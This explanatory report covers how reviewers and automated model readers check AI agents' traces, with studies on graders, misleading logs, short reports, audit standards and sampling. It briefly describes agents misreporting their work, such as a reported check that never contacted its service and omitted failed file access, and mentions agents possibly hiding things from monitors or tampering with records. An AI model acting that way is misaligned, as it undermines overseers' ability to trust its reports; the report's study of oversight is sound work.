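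Other mistakes were things the agent hadn't done, such as ticking the residents' box or scrolling down to the appetisers. Even a full trace contains only the pages an agent visited and the options it chose, so a reader has to think of the alternatives. Every participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, but had no easy way to check. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

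Nobody has yet measured whether traces help people review agents' code in ordinary work. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers would see the code changes alone, the raw trace, or evidence extracted from the trace. The experiment would mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, which matters more than their speed or confidence.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than the display. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The charity's manager may know nothing about agents but probably knows where staff buy train tickets, and so which sellers a search for "rail" would miss.

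## Can software read the trace for people?

Developers skip much of what their agents write, and people who did study traces in experiments still accepted many wrong answers. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that records of an agent's reasoning and tool calls are usually too long for a person to review, and that a model's own explanation of its output is unreliable. One reply is that people don't need to read the record, because a language model can do it for far less than an engineer's time costs.

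### Searching, grading and summarising

An automated reader is a language model that reads a trace for someone. The charity's bookkeeper could use one in several ways on the train-fare run.

The bookkeeper could have the model search the trace, for example for every tool call that returned an error. That search would lead to the refunds file. But a search finds only what the bookkeeper asks about. If the bookkeeper asked only about errors in opening the card statement, the model would correctly find none, and the run would appear to have no errors.

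A grader gives a verdict, such as pass or fail on "Did the agent take account of refunds?" It can go wrong by treating the agent's statement that refunds didn't change the total as evidence that the agent checked. Graders can also be too lenient, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found when they checked their own grader's verdicts by hand.

A summary might read, "The agent found nine train payments, considered refunds and entered the total." Each part is defensible, but the bookkeeper wouldn't learn that an attempt to open the file had failed. Linking each sentence to the log would help if the linked lines supported the sentences. Lotz and Wenzel cite research on current models with web search, which found that roughly a quarter to a half of citations led to a real, relevant source that didn't support the specific claim. The rate for traces may be lower because log lines are simpler than scientific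 papers, but someone would have to open the links to check.

These uses also differ in how easily a person can check them. If a search finds an error, the bookkeeper can confirm it by looking at one line. To find out what a summary has left out, the bookkeeper would have to read the log.

### Decisions the user would want to check

Search works well when the reader knows what to ask, but a decision that nobody thought to ask about is harder to find. Early tests of automated readers, such as TRAIL and Who and When in 2025, measured how well models could locate errors in agents' traces. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider class of decisions, including reasonable ones that the user should still have had the chance to make.

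The researchers searched recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents on Python software for moments when the user pushed back. The user might have corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement because of something it had done. The researchers traced each complaint to the decision that prompted it and cut off the record just before the complaint. They then gave a model the remaining record and asked it to name the decision that the user most needed to confirm.

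The researchers were looking for answers called "verification points". Each one states what the agent decided, how that affected the task, and what choice the agent should have given back to the user. In one example, an agent's clean-up of old sessions risked deleting saved data that the user had asked to keep, so the agent should have let the user decide whether the clean-up should go ahead in that form. Each verification point comes with one or two passages from the record that are enough to prove it.

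The test has 100 sessions with one verification point each. The researchers left out sessions where they found a second decision of the same kind, so that there would be only one right answer. Two reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100. Because the test uses real complaints, the researchers didn't have to guess what users care about. But users complain only about what they notice, so the test contains no decisions that everyone missed, and an automated reader would be most useful for finding those.

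The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Given the raw record, they scored 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for naming the right decision, with some credit for partial matches. They cited at least one of the right passages in 34% to 55% of sessions.

Models seem to do worse on longer records, which are the ones people most want help with. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. In the shortest third, where the median record was about 9,500 tokens, the models cited a correct passage 67% of the time. In the longest third, where the median was about 86,000 tokens, they did so 42% of the time. Length may not explain the whole drop, because longer sessions may be harder for other reasons, and they contain more passages to choose from.

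The researchers also wrote a program that regroups a record by user request, placing each request beside what the agent did about it and what the agent replied. The program doesn't call a language model. In the longest third of sessions, regrouping raised the share with a correct citation from 42% to 53%. Across all sessions, it improved citations for all eight models and the naming of decisions for seven.

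Even then, the three models examined most closely fully identified only 41 to 45 of the 100 decisions. They had received the whole record, so they had the necessary passages in every case they missed. People made the same kind of mistake when they accepted wrong answers with the evidence on the screen. Readers can have a complete record and still fail to recognise the problem in it.

More capable models, or the same models with more reasoning, would probably do better. The researchers turned reasoning off for six of the eight models and set it to low for the other two, and more capable models are now available.

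### False alarms

In the main test, every session contained a decision worth raising, and the models' instructions stated this. In practice, a reader also has to recognise when there is nothing to report. Sun and colleagues therefore gave three models 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't, and asked of each session whether it contained anything worth telling the user.

| Model and form of record | Flagged when there was a decision to raise | Flagged when there was none |
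|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, regrouped | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, regrouped | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3, regrouped | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna looks impressive in the first column, but it flagged nearly everything. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs and 100 of them contain a decision worth raising. The number of alerts is:

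alerts = 100 × share flagged when there is a decision + 900 × share flagged when there is none

With raw records, GLM-5.3 would raise 370 alerts, of which 46, or about one in eight, would be right. A person who read 370 runs chosen at random would expect to find 37 of the decisions, nine fewer than with the model. With regrouped records, it would raise 198 alerts, of which 54, or 27%, would be right. Reading 198 runs at random would turn up about 20 decisions, so following the alerts would find nearly three times as many. With raw records, Luna would flag 882 of the 1,000 runs for review.

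The figure of 100 in 1,000 is invented, and alerts would be right more often if such decisions were more common. In this example, most of GLM-5.3's improvement comes from raising fewer false alarms. A company comparing automated readers should ask for both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because a model with a high detection rate may be one that flags everything.

Sun and colleagues also had the coding agent Codex stop at set points to review its code and records before continuing or reporting a result. They ran five research tasks adapted from known failures, each once with the reviews and once without.

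In one task, without the reviews, Codex reported that its check of an outside service had passed. With the reviews, it found that the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, and it told the user that the connection was untested. In another task, a classifier's score rose from 86 to 90 out of 120 after the agent added 80 training examples. The review found that eight of these examples came from altered copies of the validation data, the examples set aside to test the classifier, so the higher score wasn't good evidence of improvement.

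Five tasks with one run each can't show how often such reviews work, especially because the researchers chose tasks with a known problem to find. But the agent had to check specific things, such as where the extra training data had come from, by looking at the data and code instead of relying on its own summary.

### When the log misleads a grader

An automated reader often sees both the trace and the finished work, and the trace can distract it from the work. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, tested this with agents that make videos. The agent plans a clip and calls a tool to generate it. A second model then judges whether the clip shows what the user requested. If the judge rejects the clip, the agent tries again.

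Xu generated clips from requests with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. After discarding unclear cases, Xu had 50 clips that showed the second event and 59 that didn't, usually because the person got no further than the first. Judges saw 16 frames from each clip and decided whether the second event had happened. Sometimes they also saw a log that listed the video tool's run as successful and both events as found by an automatic check. The frames were the same with or without the log, so any change in the verdict came from the text.

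The table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted a clip when the second event was missing. The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Judge | Frames only | Frames and log | With log, told to use only the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
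| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The log misled all three Qwen models, and the largest was no more resistant than the smallest. Telling them to ignore the text helped, but not enough. A log that described a different second event caused the opposite error. Given that log, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected every correct clip, though it had accepted 82% of them from the frames alone.

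Xu's log falsely reported that a check had found both events, which could explain why the judges accepted failed clips. Xu also tested a log without that line on 36 of the failed clips. It held only the request, the plan and a "success" status from the video tool, which meant that the tool had finished, not that the woman had drunk anything. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72% of these clips with this log and 14% without it. For the 32B model the figures were 25% and 8%, so the false check did cause much of its trouble in the first experiment.

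### Where the effect disappeared

The log hardly changed the verdicts of judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted seven of the 59 clips without the log and eight with it. The evidence for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 is thinner, because Xu's budget covered only 34 clips without the event for the former and ten for the latter. DeepSeek-V4, which read a written description of the frames rather than the frames themselves, went from 6% wrong acceptances to 9%. Xu suspects that the Qwen models learned from their training data to treat tool output as authoritative, while the others learned to give it little weight.

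Some misleading text still affected the newer models. When Xu put the false statement into subtitles on the video, GPT-5.4-mini's wrong acceptances rose from 12% to 27%. In a smaller test, judges decided whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. Claude Opus 5 accepted all 17 matching pairs without a log, but only 13 when the log included a statement that the agent had changed the character. Xu describes the model as unmoved in this test, but the log seems to have affected its judgments.

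Clear footage also protected the Qwen models from accepting the wrong clip. Xu repeated the test with real videos of people doing something plainly different from the request, and a log claiming that they had done what was asked raised acceptance by at most 20 percentage points. Xu's explanation is that the text shifts a judge's estimate by a roughly fixed amount, which matters most when the frames leave it unsure. In terms of odds:

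odds after reading the log = odds from the frames × weight of the log

Suppose the log multiplies the odds by 30. If the frames suggest a 10% chance that the woman drank, the odds are 1 to 9, and the log raises the chance to 77%. If the frames suggest a chance of one in a thousand, the log raises it only to 3%. The factor of 30 is invented, but the pattern fits the near misses. It fits less well with the results for clear, correct videos whose logs listed the wrong action. The Qwen models' acceptance rates for those videos fell from 80–89% to 21% or less, so the models wrongly rejected good work even when the footage was clear.

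The experiment used one family of open models and a modest set of clips that Xu labelled, and judging a video differs from judging code or a budget. But a grader could make a similar mistake with the charity's run. The log accurately records that the agent wrote 1,146.20 into the budget sheet and read the same figure back, and a grader could easily take those two successful calls as confirmation that the figure is right.

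### One model's mistake in another model's evidence

Xu then simulated the whole cycle of judging and repair with the 36 failed clips. Qwen3-VL-8B, shown the log, accepted 26 of them straight away. The agent never got the chance to fix those, because only rejected clips go back for another attempt. It replaced the other ten with good ones, so the judge reported that all 36 had passed when 28% had. More attempts could not have helped:

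highest possible share of good clips = 1 − share of failed clips accepted at the first judgement

The agent wasn't trying to fool anyone. In one version, a language model chose how to respond to each rejection. It always made a new clip, even though adding narration to the file would have cost a fraction as much.

Companies often run a cheap check during the work and a stronger one at the end, but the stronger check can become less reliable when it includes the first one's result. When Xu wrote the 8B model's verdict into the log before the 32B model judged the clip, the larger model's wrong acceptances rose from 25% to 69%. It was mostly repeating the smaller model's answer, so a company using both checks would have been better off leaving that answer out of the log given to the larger model.

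Xu's remedy is to give a judge only the evidence that can settle the question. The judge gets the frames for "Does the woman drink?" and the log for "Did the agent write a plan first?" With frames alone, the 8B model wrongly accepted five of the 36 failed clips instead of 26, and the final share of good clips rose from 28% to 86%. The cost per clip tripled, mainly because the agent now had to remake the failed clips.

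The log was still useful for questions about the process. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had done badly on the videos, read 70 constructed logs and was right every time about whether any tool call had returned an error. It was right about whether the agent had planned first 89% of the time from the log alone and 93% when it also saw the frames. The charity could therefore trust a cheap model to look for the failed call, but a separate check of the total should start from the card statement and the refunds file.

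### Who checks the reader?

Lotz and Wenzel point out that a laboratory tests an analyser against reference samples and then uses it without rechecking every result. This works because the task stays the same and the samples represent it. An automated reader that always checks whether any tool call returned an error is a good candidate for the same kind of testing. A company can plant errors in some logs, leave others clean, and count the reader's mistakes. If the reader has to report "anything worrying", its task differs for every run, so good results on last month's runs are weaker evidence that it will handle the next one correctly.

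People also need to check some of the runs the model clears, because checking the alerts can't reveal what it missed. In the example of 1,000 runs, GLM-5.3 with regrouped records would clear 802, and 46 of those would contain a decision worth raising. A person who read 50 of the cleared runs at random would find about three of these on average, with roughly a 5% chance of finding none. Reading 50 runs is manageable if they are short. However, these estimates assume that the person would recognise the decisions, which the experiments with human reviewers give some reason to doubt.

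Using a second model to check the first is cheaper, but the result can depend on which model does the checking. Sun and colleagues had two models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, mark the answers in their test. GLM-5.2 gave Claude Sonnet 5 0.46 for naming the right decision, while Qwen3.7-Max gave it 0.30. The two markers agreed for all eight models on whether regrouping the record had helped. Their scores were more reliable for comparing two methods than for measuring how good either one was.

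Agents may also learn to hide things from an automated reader or tamper with the record it reads. METR's *Updates* list three-week tests of the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, each of which found new weaknesses. They also list an October post arguing that companies should protect the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

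Even with an honest agent and a capable automated reader, a short summary has to leave out most of a long run, just as the agent's own report does. A separate reader has advantages over the agent, since it can work from the log without the agent's narration and can answer further questions. But if the charity's manager gets two sentences from the reader instead of two from the agent, the manager is better off only if one of the reader's sentences mentions the refunds file.

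## Can the record be cut without losing what a reviewer needs?

The obvious way to shorten a record is to stop requiring parts of it. In 2021, the US government relaxed the billing rules that many people blamed for long clinical notes, so doctors could write shorter ones.

### After a requirement went away

Doctors in the US bill each office visit under a code, with higher codes for more complex visits. The code used to depend partly on the history and physical examination in the doctor's note, which gave doctors a reason to record more of both. On 1 January 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the government's Medicare insurance, dropped that rule and let doctors choose the code by the difficulty of the medical decision or the time they spent.

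*Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) compared the last four months of 2020 with the same months of 2021. It estimated writing time from the keyboard and mouse activity of 18,392 doctors.

| Specialty | Minutes per visit, late 2020 | Minutes per visit, late 2021 | Fall in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 5.99 | 5.72 | 16.2 |
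| Family medicine | 5.66 | 5.43 | 13.8 |
| Cardiology | 4.39 | 4.18 | 12.6 |
| Orthopaedics | 2.53 | 2.43 | 6.6 |

A family doctor with 48 visits a week would save about 11 minutes. CMS had expected a saving of only 19 seconds a visit, so the result was not far below the forecast. But the new rule may not explain the whole saving. Writing time was already falling slightly before 2021, and it fell by 4% to 5% in all four specialties, even though orthopaedic surgeons have far fewer affected visits than family doctors do. Over 40% of the doctors in each specialty did not cut their writing time.

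In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes for the research arm of Epic, which sells medical records software. The average note grew from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, giving readers more to read, even though the time spent writing it fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, and those who cut the most came from many specialties, so the work itself didn't rule out shorter notes.

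### Why the notes stayed long

In an article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, a researcher who had studied the first months of the change suggested that doctors need time to alter writing styles developed over years. That is plausible, but the average note was still longer two years later.

Templates are another reason, because a template built for an old rule keeps producing text until somebody rewrites it. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at a teaching hospital and spent about 100 hours watching staff work. One surgeon had designed the standard templates to satisfy every financial and legal requirement, including a minimum number of body systems in the examination. Another doubted that some details in operation notes were required, but said "our coders are convinced that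 they are". These accounts show that a clinician's view of what the rules require may matter less than the view of whoever processes the bill, although they mostly concern hospital notes and so can't directly explain the outpatient figures.

Clinicians also write records for readers other than billing staff. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interview studies, found that clinicians write too much because they fear lawsuits and because guidance and targets require paperwork for assessing their performance. The 2021 change did not remove either of these reasons.

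One academic medical centre gave its doctors leaner templates when the rules changed. According to *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices*, 64 primary-care clinicians then spent 0.84 minutes (7.8%) less on notes per appointment, but their notes did not become significantly shorter. Many preferred their own templates, and some didn't know the new ones existed. Clinicians who used the new templates shortened their notes more than the others, though people who choose a lean template may already want to write less.

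*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* reports a bigger cut, with new templates shortening notes by an average of 40% on an inpatient general medicine service. The templates' designers had agreed on standards with the senior doctors on three campuses and tested the templates with their intended users. By analogy, a company that drops a reporting rule for its agents should also remove it from their instructions and from whatever grades their reports.

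### What the doctors noticed

Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, asked 87 primary-care doctors in San Francisco what had changed. 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems (questions about symptoms in each part of the body), and 41% on the history and examination. But the doctors who felt the most relief were not the ones whose measured writing time had fallen most.

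The doctors may have been wrong about the time, or may have been describing effort that software doesn't measure, such as remembering how many items a code required. They weren't just giving favourable answers about the new rules, since only 5% reported less work on the assessment and plan, which the change did not target, and 27% reported more. This part of the note gives the doctor's judgement of what is wrong and what to do about it, so some of the saved effort may have gone into text that colleagues need.

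Doctors rated their own notes on a scale from 1 (mostly for billing) to 10 (mostly for patient care), and the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3, a change barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The American Medical Association, which paid for the study, had helped bring in the new rules, and the hospital had trained its doctors in them. An editorial from the association, reported in Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022), argued that note length and screen time are imperfect measures of the burden on doctors. They are no better at measuring the benefit to readers, and none of these studies tested whether a colleague could find the important facts more easily.

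### A short document in front of a full file

Audit standards instead require auditors to keep the whole file and write a short document for reviewers to read first. Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, an American auditor must list every significant finding or issue in an "engagement completion document", and either explain each one there or refer to the papers that do. The list must include disagreements within the team, changes in the assessment of risk, and anything that made a procedure significantly difficult to carry out. The refunds file that the charity's agent couldn't open would belong on that list.

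The international rules make this summary optional. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian version of the guidance, calls it a completion memorandum and suggests writing one may also help auditors notice an objective they can't meet. Under the same guidance, auditors don't need a separate checklist for anything the file already demonstrates. For example, a signed engagement letter is enough to show that the client agreed to the terms.

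Haddon-Cave recommended a similar arrangement after the Nimrod disaster. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document for its whole life, supported by a single register of risks. He wanted to call it a "Risk Case" because he thought "Safety Case" implied that the aircraft was already safe. His six principles were that it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, had already advised that a safety case need not contain every detail of a risk assessment if it refers to the methods used and to where the details are.

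Such pointers can also mislead. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams with a claim that all hazards are acceptably controlled and a reference to a hazard log, where the argument is less straightforward. A reader who doesn't follow the reference sees only the claim. Kelly also warned that colourful diagrams make people overconfident, as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI experiment may have done.

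### Linking an answer to its evidence

Software can assemble the short layer from an agent's run. The HANSEL system (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) starts with a web agent's answer and picks out the pages that support it. The researchers first went through 96 recorded runs by hand. The average run had 12 steps and five pages, but a person needed only about three of the steps and two of the pages to trace the answer.

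GPT-5.4, a language model, then selected 227 of the 497 pages, including about 182 of the 211 that people had marked as evidence, so it missed roughly one in seven. HANSEL opens each selected page with the agent's searches and filters applied and the relevant text highlighted. If an agent has looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on that page. But the pages are live, so they may have changed since the agent saw them.

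In an experiment, 14 people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with source links for the other four, and could open the full trace with either one. They had to submit the right answer, correcting the agent's if necessary.

| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the person submitted the right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
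| Right submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

People were clearly faster with HANSEL. They were also much more confident, but accuracy differed by only four answers out of 56, which could easily be chance. Some mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether those steps were correct. People may also have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching and had asked them for correct answers.

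HANSEL can also leave out failures that a reviewer needs to know about, a weakness the experiment didn't test. Zhang and colleagues did not count failed attempts or blocked pages as evidence, and they told the model to leave blocked pages out. That suits a user who wants to confirm what an answer is based on. In the charity's train-fare run, though, the most important log entry showed that access to the refunds file was refused, and a rule like this would remove it. The user would notice that no refunds page appeared only if they thought to look for one.

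### Rearranging a long run

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on research runs that last for hours. Before building anything, they interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

Their system, Atlas, draws a run as a tree with the user's research question at the root. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the ruled-out branches include a reason. Users can also arrange the resulting papers, experiments and findings in six ways, such as a table or a timeline, and trace each item back to the decision that led to it.

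In the main experiment, 14 researchers each supplied two research questions. An agent worked on each question on its own for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, mostly papers it had found. The researchers then had 20 minutes to review each run, using Atlas for one and an ordinary chat window with a file viewer for the other. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and median workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

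The chat window contained the full transcript, including the directions the agent had rejected, so Atlas users had no facts about the run that chat users lacked. Rearranging the same record made it feel much easier to use. But people were judging their own understanding, and the experiment did not measure whether they caught more mistakes. In the HANSEL and Magentic-UI experiments, confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

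In a week-long trial with six of the researchers, the chat summary led one of them to believe that an experiment had run properly, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Most of the six stayed in the chat and did not find the other views of their results on their own, which is a reason to put failures in whatever people see first.

### What a complete log can lack

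Better displays can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a technically complete trace may still omit who had the authority for an action. A log can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised that recipient, which policy allowed it, or who can retract it. A record of every edit to a shared file doesn't show why the file was part of the job.

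Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see what a reader could learn about how each system controls its agents. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, and limits on authority in 17. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only two clearly described a way to repair the effects afterwards. One person classified the documents, which were chosen for their detail, so the counts don't show how common these controls are in practice. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish. The argument about authority doesn't depend on the counts, because permissions are often stored in a different system from the log.

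Keeping everything does not fix this, and it creates privacy risks. A full log may expose customers' records, passwords and employees' activity to developers or auditors who don't need to see them. Shi and DiFranzo propose limiting who can see logs and how long companies keep them, and giving each kind of reader a different view. A developer might see every step, while a customer sees only the action that affected them, the authority for it and how to challenge it. Every view would carry the same identifier, so anyone investigating a dispute could find the underlying event.

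### A short report on 60 steps

Suppose the charity's manager asks an agent to match March's 48 supplier invoices, numbered 101 to 148, to payments on the bank statement. The agent takes 60 steps. It opens the invoices one at a time in steps 2 to 49 and the bank statement in step 50, then looks for matches. Its short report might read as follows.

| Part | Entry | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
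| Request | Match March's 48 supplier invoices to bank payments. The agent may read the finance folder and edit one sheet, but may not pay anyone. | Manager's message; permission record |
| Claim | 43 invoices match a payment to the same supplier for the same amount. | Steps 2–50 and 52 |
| Assumption | One payment of £150 covers invoices 112 (£90) and 113 (£60), from the same supplier. | Steps 13, 14 and 53 |
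| Exception | Invoice 127 is for £480, but the charity paid £408. | Steps 28 and 54 |
| Exception | No March payment matches invoice 140, for £215. | Steps 41 and 55 |
| Exception | The amount on invoice 119 is illegible. | Step 20 |
| Not checked | Credit notes: the system refused access twice. | Steps 56 and 57 |
| Not checked | Payments after 31 March; whether the goods arrived. | No record |

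This takes about a minute to read. The raw trace would take more than two hours, assuming 600 tokens for each invoice, 6,000 for the bank statement and 9,000 for the agent's narration.

The report also brings together facts that are far apart in the trace. For example, the charity paid £72 too little on invoice 127, and the agent never opened the credit notes, but these facts are 28 steps apart in the trace. Somebody may have swapped two digits, or the supplier may have issued a credit note for £72, so a reviewer who sees both facts together knows to check the credit notes next.

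The next table applies the experienced-auditor test to the short report and the raw trace separately.

| What the outsider needs | Short report alone | Raw trace alone |
|---|---|---|
| The work | In outline, but not how the agent matched suppliers' names | Yes, after reading 60 steps |
| The evidence | No, only references to it | Yes |
| The conclusions | Yes | Yes, but scattered |
| Who did and reviewed it, and when | No | The agent and the times, but no reviewer |

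The short report fails the test. Adding the model's version, the date and the reviewer's name would fix the last row, but the report would still not contain the evidence. The raw trace comes closer because it lacks only the review. But AS 1215 also calls for a file organised to give "a clear link to the significant findings or issues", and requires the completion document, so an auditor could not hand over just the 60 steps in order. The short report and the log would pass together if the reviewer's name were added and the references worked.

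Passing would not prove that the 43 matches were right, so the reviewer should still open a few of those invoices. The reviewer should also read the permission record itself, because the agent's description of its authority is weak evidence of what the manager allowed.

### Who decides what goes in it?

The agent chooses what to put in the short report, so it may leave out what a reviewer needs. Agents already omit most of what they do from their ordinary reports, and a reviewer can't rely on an agent that left out the refunds file to list its own failures.

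The surrounding software can fill in much of the form without the agent's input. It can list every failed call, every file the agent changed and every permission it used, and count the invoices in the folder and the rows in the finished sheet. If it had done this for the train fares, the manager would have seen "1 failed call: refunds file" beside the agent's claim that the total was after refunds. Somebody would still have to sort through the errors on a long run with dozens of harmless ones, but grouping repeated failures on the same file would shorten the list.

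Assumptions are harder to record, because software can't list a choice that left no mark in the log. To report its assumption, the agent that priced tickets for the Seattle Aquarium would have had to realise that it was assuming something about where the family lived. Asking agents for their assumptions probably exposes some of these choices, but a blank entry doesn't mean the agent made none.

A short form can also turn into a checklist. The entry "Whether the goods arrived" would apply to every reconciliation the agent did, and by the tenth report the manager would have stopped reading it. A standing limit like this belongs in a single description of what the agent's job covers, and each report should include only what is specific to that run. The company could also review its last hundred reports and drop any entry that never changed and never led anyone to act. Somebody has to be responsible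 for this, or the form will grow the way the surgeons' templates did.

### Reading some logs in full

Another safeguard is to choose some runs at random and compare their short reports with the complete logs. The chance of finding at least one misleading report is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of reports that mislead × chance the reader recognises one)^(number of logs read)

| Share of reports that mislead | Logs read | If the reader always recognises one | If the reader recognises half |
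|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 5% | 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 60 | 45% | 26% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. It is also slow, since reading 60 logs as long as the invoice run would take about 138 hours.

A faster method is to pick claims at random from many reports and read only the evidence for those. At two minutes each, 60 claims would take two hours. This can reveal false claims but not omissions, because the reviewer only looks up what the reports mention. A company could check many claims this way and read a handful of complete logs to look for omissions.

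The reviewer should choose which runs to open after the runs are finished. Audit teams put extra effort into the jobs they expected their firm to inspect, and staff who knew which runs a reviewer would open could likewise tidy up those reports. Under AS 1215, auditors record how they drew a sample, for example every 40th invoice starting with number 452, so that someone else can repeat the selection. A company that draws runs at random can get the same benefit by saving the list of runs it picked.

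Sampling shows roughly how reliable the short reports are as a group, but it will miss most individual errors. If a reviewer reads 60 of 1,000 logs, the other 940 reports go unchecked. A run that moves a large sum of money or can't be undone needs its own check, even if it isn't in the sample.
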